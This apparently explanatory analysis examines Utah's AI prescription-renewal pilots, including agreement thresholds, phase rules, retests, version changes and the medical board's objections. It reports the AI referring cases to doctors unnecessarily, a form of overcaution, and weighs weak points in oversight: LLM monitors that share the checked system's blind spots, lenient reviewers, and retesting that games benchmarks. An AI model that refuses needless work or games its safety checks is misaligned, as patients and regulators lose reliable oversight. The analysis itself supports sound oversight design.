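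Reviewing every case in phase two limits the harm a poor system can do, provided that someone acts on the results promptly. If doctors disagreed with 3% of its decisions, Legion's AI would reach its tenth disagreement after about 333 requests on average and could no longer pass. If the state restored prior review immediately, about ten patients would have received a renewal that a doctor questioned. If it waited for all 1,000 requests, about 30 would have.

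### Does asking for a lab result count as a disagreement?

Doctronic's results from its first five months show that the disagreement rate depends heavily on what counts as a disagreement. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those and wanted more information, such as lab results, in the other 9%. The AI passed the remaining 28% to a doctor. Doctors thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overcautious in the rest.

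These figures support at least three agreement rates:

| What counts as a disagreement | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| The doctor rejects the renewal outright | 100% of recommended renewals |
| The doctor rejects it or wants more information | 91% of recommended renewals |
| As above, or the doctor thinks the AI should not have passed on the case | 85% of all cases |

Under the first definition, Doctronic's AI would easily meet Legion's 98% threshold. Under the second, it would have about 22 disagreements in 250 renewals, and the limit is four. A system with a true disagreement rate of 9% has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing Legion's first phase.

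A doctor's request for more information should count as a disagreement with the AI in any decision about ending prior review. Without the doctor's review, the AI would have sent the prescription and nobody would have asked for the lab result. The agreement also assigns the AI to check whether patients have had the appropriate lab tests. An unnecessary referral to a doctor is different because it takes time but doesn't send out an unsafe prescription. The state called this kind of overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

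The protocol must also specify which cases count toward the agreement rate. Suppose that Legion's AI recommends 180 renewals in its first 250 requests and refers the other 70 to a doctor. If doctors disagree with four of the renewals and none of the referrals, agreement is 98.4% across all requests, which passes, but only 97.8% for the renewals, which fails. Counting only the renewals also raises the upper bound on the disagreement rate from 3.6% to 5.0%.

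Doctors also disagree with each other, which is one objection to a strict definition. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors also agree 91% of the time, a doctor who took Legion's test in place of the AI would almost certainly fail. A system could then reach 98% only if its reviewers were unusually lenient or tended to accept whatever it recommended.

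The state could deal with this by having two doctors judge each case separately, without seeing the AI's recommendation. It could then allow the AI to disagree with the doctors only slightly more often than they disagree with each other. Doctronic's agreement doesn't require a second doctor, blinding, or reviewers who are independent of the company.

Doctronic's earlier results would have been a poor guide to the pilot. The company said its AI had matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, in a study whose authors included both co-founders. But those cases were urgent-care consultations, and planning treatment for a sore throat is different from deciding on a renewal that may depend on a recent blood test.

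### The Medical Board's objection and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in a letter to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They said they had learned of the agreement only after it was in place. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and drug interactions and decide whether the medicine still works.

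The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the pilot was still in phase one, so a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state also promised the board a larger role in reviewing the data and future proposals, but objected that board members should have raised the matter in a public meeting.

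This is a reasonable answer for phase one. Suspending the pilot then would have stopped the state from collecting evidence while doctors could still block bad renewals. But it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens after phase one. The letter says that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but doesn't specify what result would count.

About three months in, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Since doctors approved every prescription, that record reflects their work as well as the AI's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. The office judged these unlikely to harm typical users.

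Academic critics worried more about the pilot's oversight than about the idea itself. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, thought the idea deserved serious consideration because many patients have trouble seeing a doctor. But Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she found little information on how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, and that patients who skip a doctor's visit may miss preventive care. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI systems in medicine need their own licensing framework.

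The state has since acted on some of this criticism. It started an outside check of Doctronic's data and now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. It also lists Mello in its healthcare advisory group. It is still uncertain who pays for an AI's mistake. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that the courts had not yet had to decide.

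### The October 2026 expansion

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more healthcare pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 medicines, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic health problems. Nolla Health's AI will go further than renewals by assessing photographs of acne and prescribing creams and gels for the first time. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes separate agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health to prepare for pilots there.

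Nolla's rules are the most detailed. In the first stage, two doctors must approve every prescription. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI misses no "hard stops". A hard stop is a case that the AI must hand to a doctor because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug, such as when she is pregnant.

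The first stage will have 100 patients and the second 400, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. If each patient gets one prescription, the 95% rule allows up to five disagreements in the first stage. A system with a 5% disagreement rate would meet that rule 62% of the time, and one with a 10% rate would meet it 5.8% of the time. The rule is much looser than Legion's, but mistakes with acne creams are usually less dangerous than mistakes with psychiatric medicines.

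Because hard stops have a separate rule, good average agreement can't make up for missing a pregnancy. But the test of that rule may include very few relevant cases. If ten of the 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all ten, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 25.9%. The state also plans to have outside evaluators stress-test the systems' safeguards, and these evaluators could use invented patients to get a much larger sample.

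The newer acne and physical therapy pilots also set a withdrawal rule in advance. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's original agreement let the state intervene but didn't specify any event that would bring back full review.

By October 2026, the state had not reported that any of these systems had left phase one. The January headlines about an AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor therefore described a later stage of the plan. Doctronic's 12-month term was due to end in October, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that any extension would need a new decision.

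### Harm to patients

Agreement with a doctor is a convenient measure because the result is available at once, but the doctor and the AI can both be wrong. Doctronic's reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI fails to ask about a new medicine the patient is taking, the reviewer may see nothing wrong and approve a dangerous combination, which the test would record as an agreement.

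The state has every disagreement graded for risk, which improves on a simple count because it helps separate a missing lab result from a dangerous prescription. At three months, Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate". Grading can't detect a mistake that the doctor also missed.

To find those mistakes, someone has to follow the patients. Doctronic only has to report harm that it learns about, and it may not hear about a bad reaction that another doctor treats. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor who wrote the original prescription, although the renewal appears in a database that the doctor's records system may use. The state could contact a random sample of patients after 90 days and compare them with patients whose own clinics renewed their prescriptions. That comparison would also show whether the AI prevents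 harm by keeping people from running out of medicine. At three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

Even if doctors caught every severe error they reviewed, phases one and two would be too short to rule out rare ones. If doctors find no severe error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals without one, it could be 0.24%, or 24 in every 10,000. In phase three, doctors will review a sample of only 5–10% of Doctronic's renewals, so on average 10 to 20 severe errors would occur for each one in the sample. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, including those that doctors don't see, but it may miss the same things as the system it is checking.

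### New versions and second attempts

Doctronic's agreement doesn't tie the results to one version of the AI. In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, the company promises regular updates and says it will feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. The agreement doesn't restart the count after such a change, so doctors could review 250 renewals by one version and the state could then promote another. Mello warned of a related risk in health systems, where a vendor may substantially change an AI tool after it has been accepted, without the same scrutiny.

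The state could require Doctronic to log which version of the AI handled each renewal, report every change before making it, and return to phase one with any new model. These requirements matter more because each group of medicines is counted separately. Groups with infrequent renewals could take months to reach 250, and the AI may change several times in the meantime.

The published rules also leave open whether a company can start a new count after missing a benchmark. The office says only that a miss stops the company from advancing. If Legion could take its first test three times, a system with a 3% disagreement rate would have a 34% chance of passing at least once, up from 12.8%. For a system with a 2% rate, the chance would rise from 44% to 82%. The state could limit these increases by allowing one retest, only after the company has explained and corrected the failures, and by requiring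 more cases the second time.
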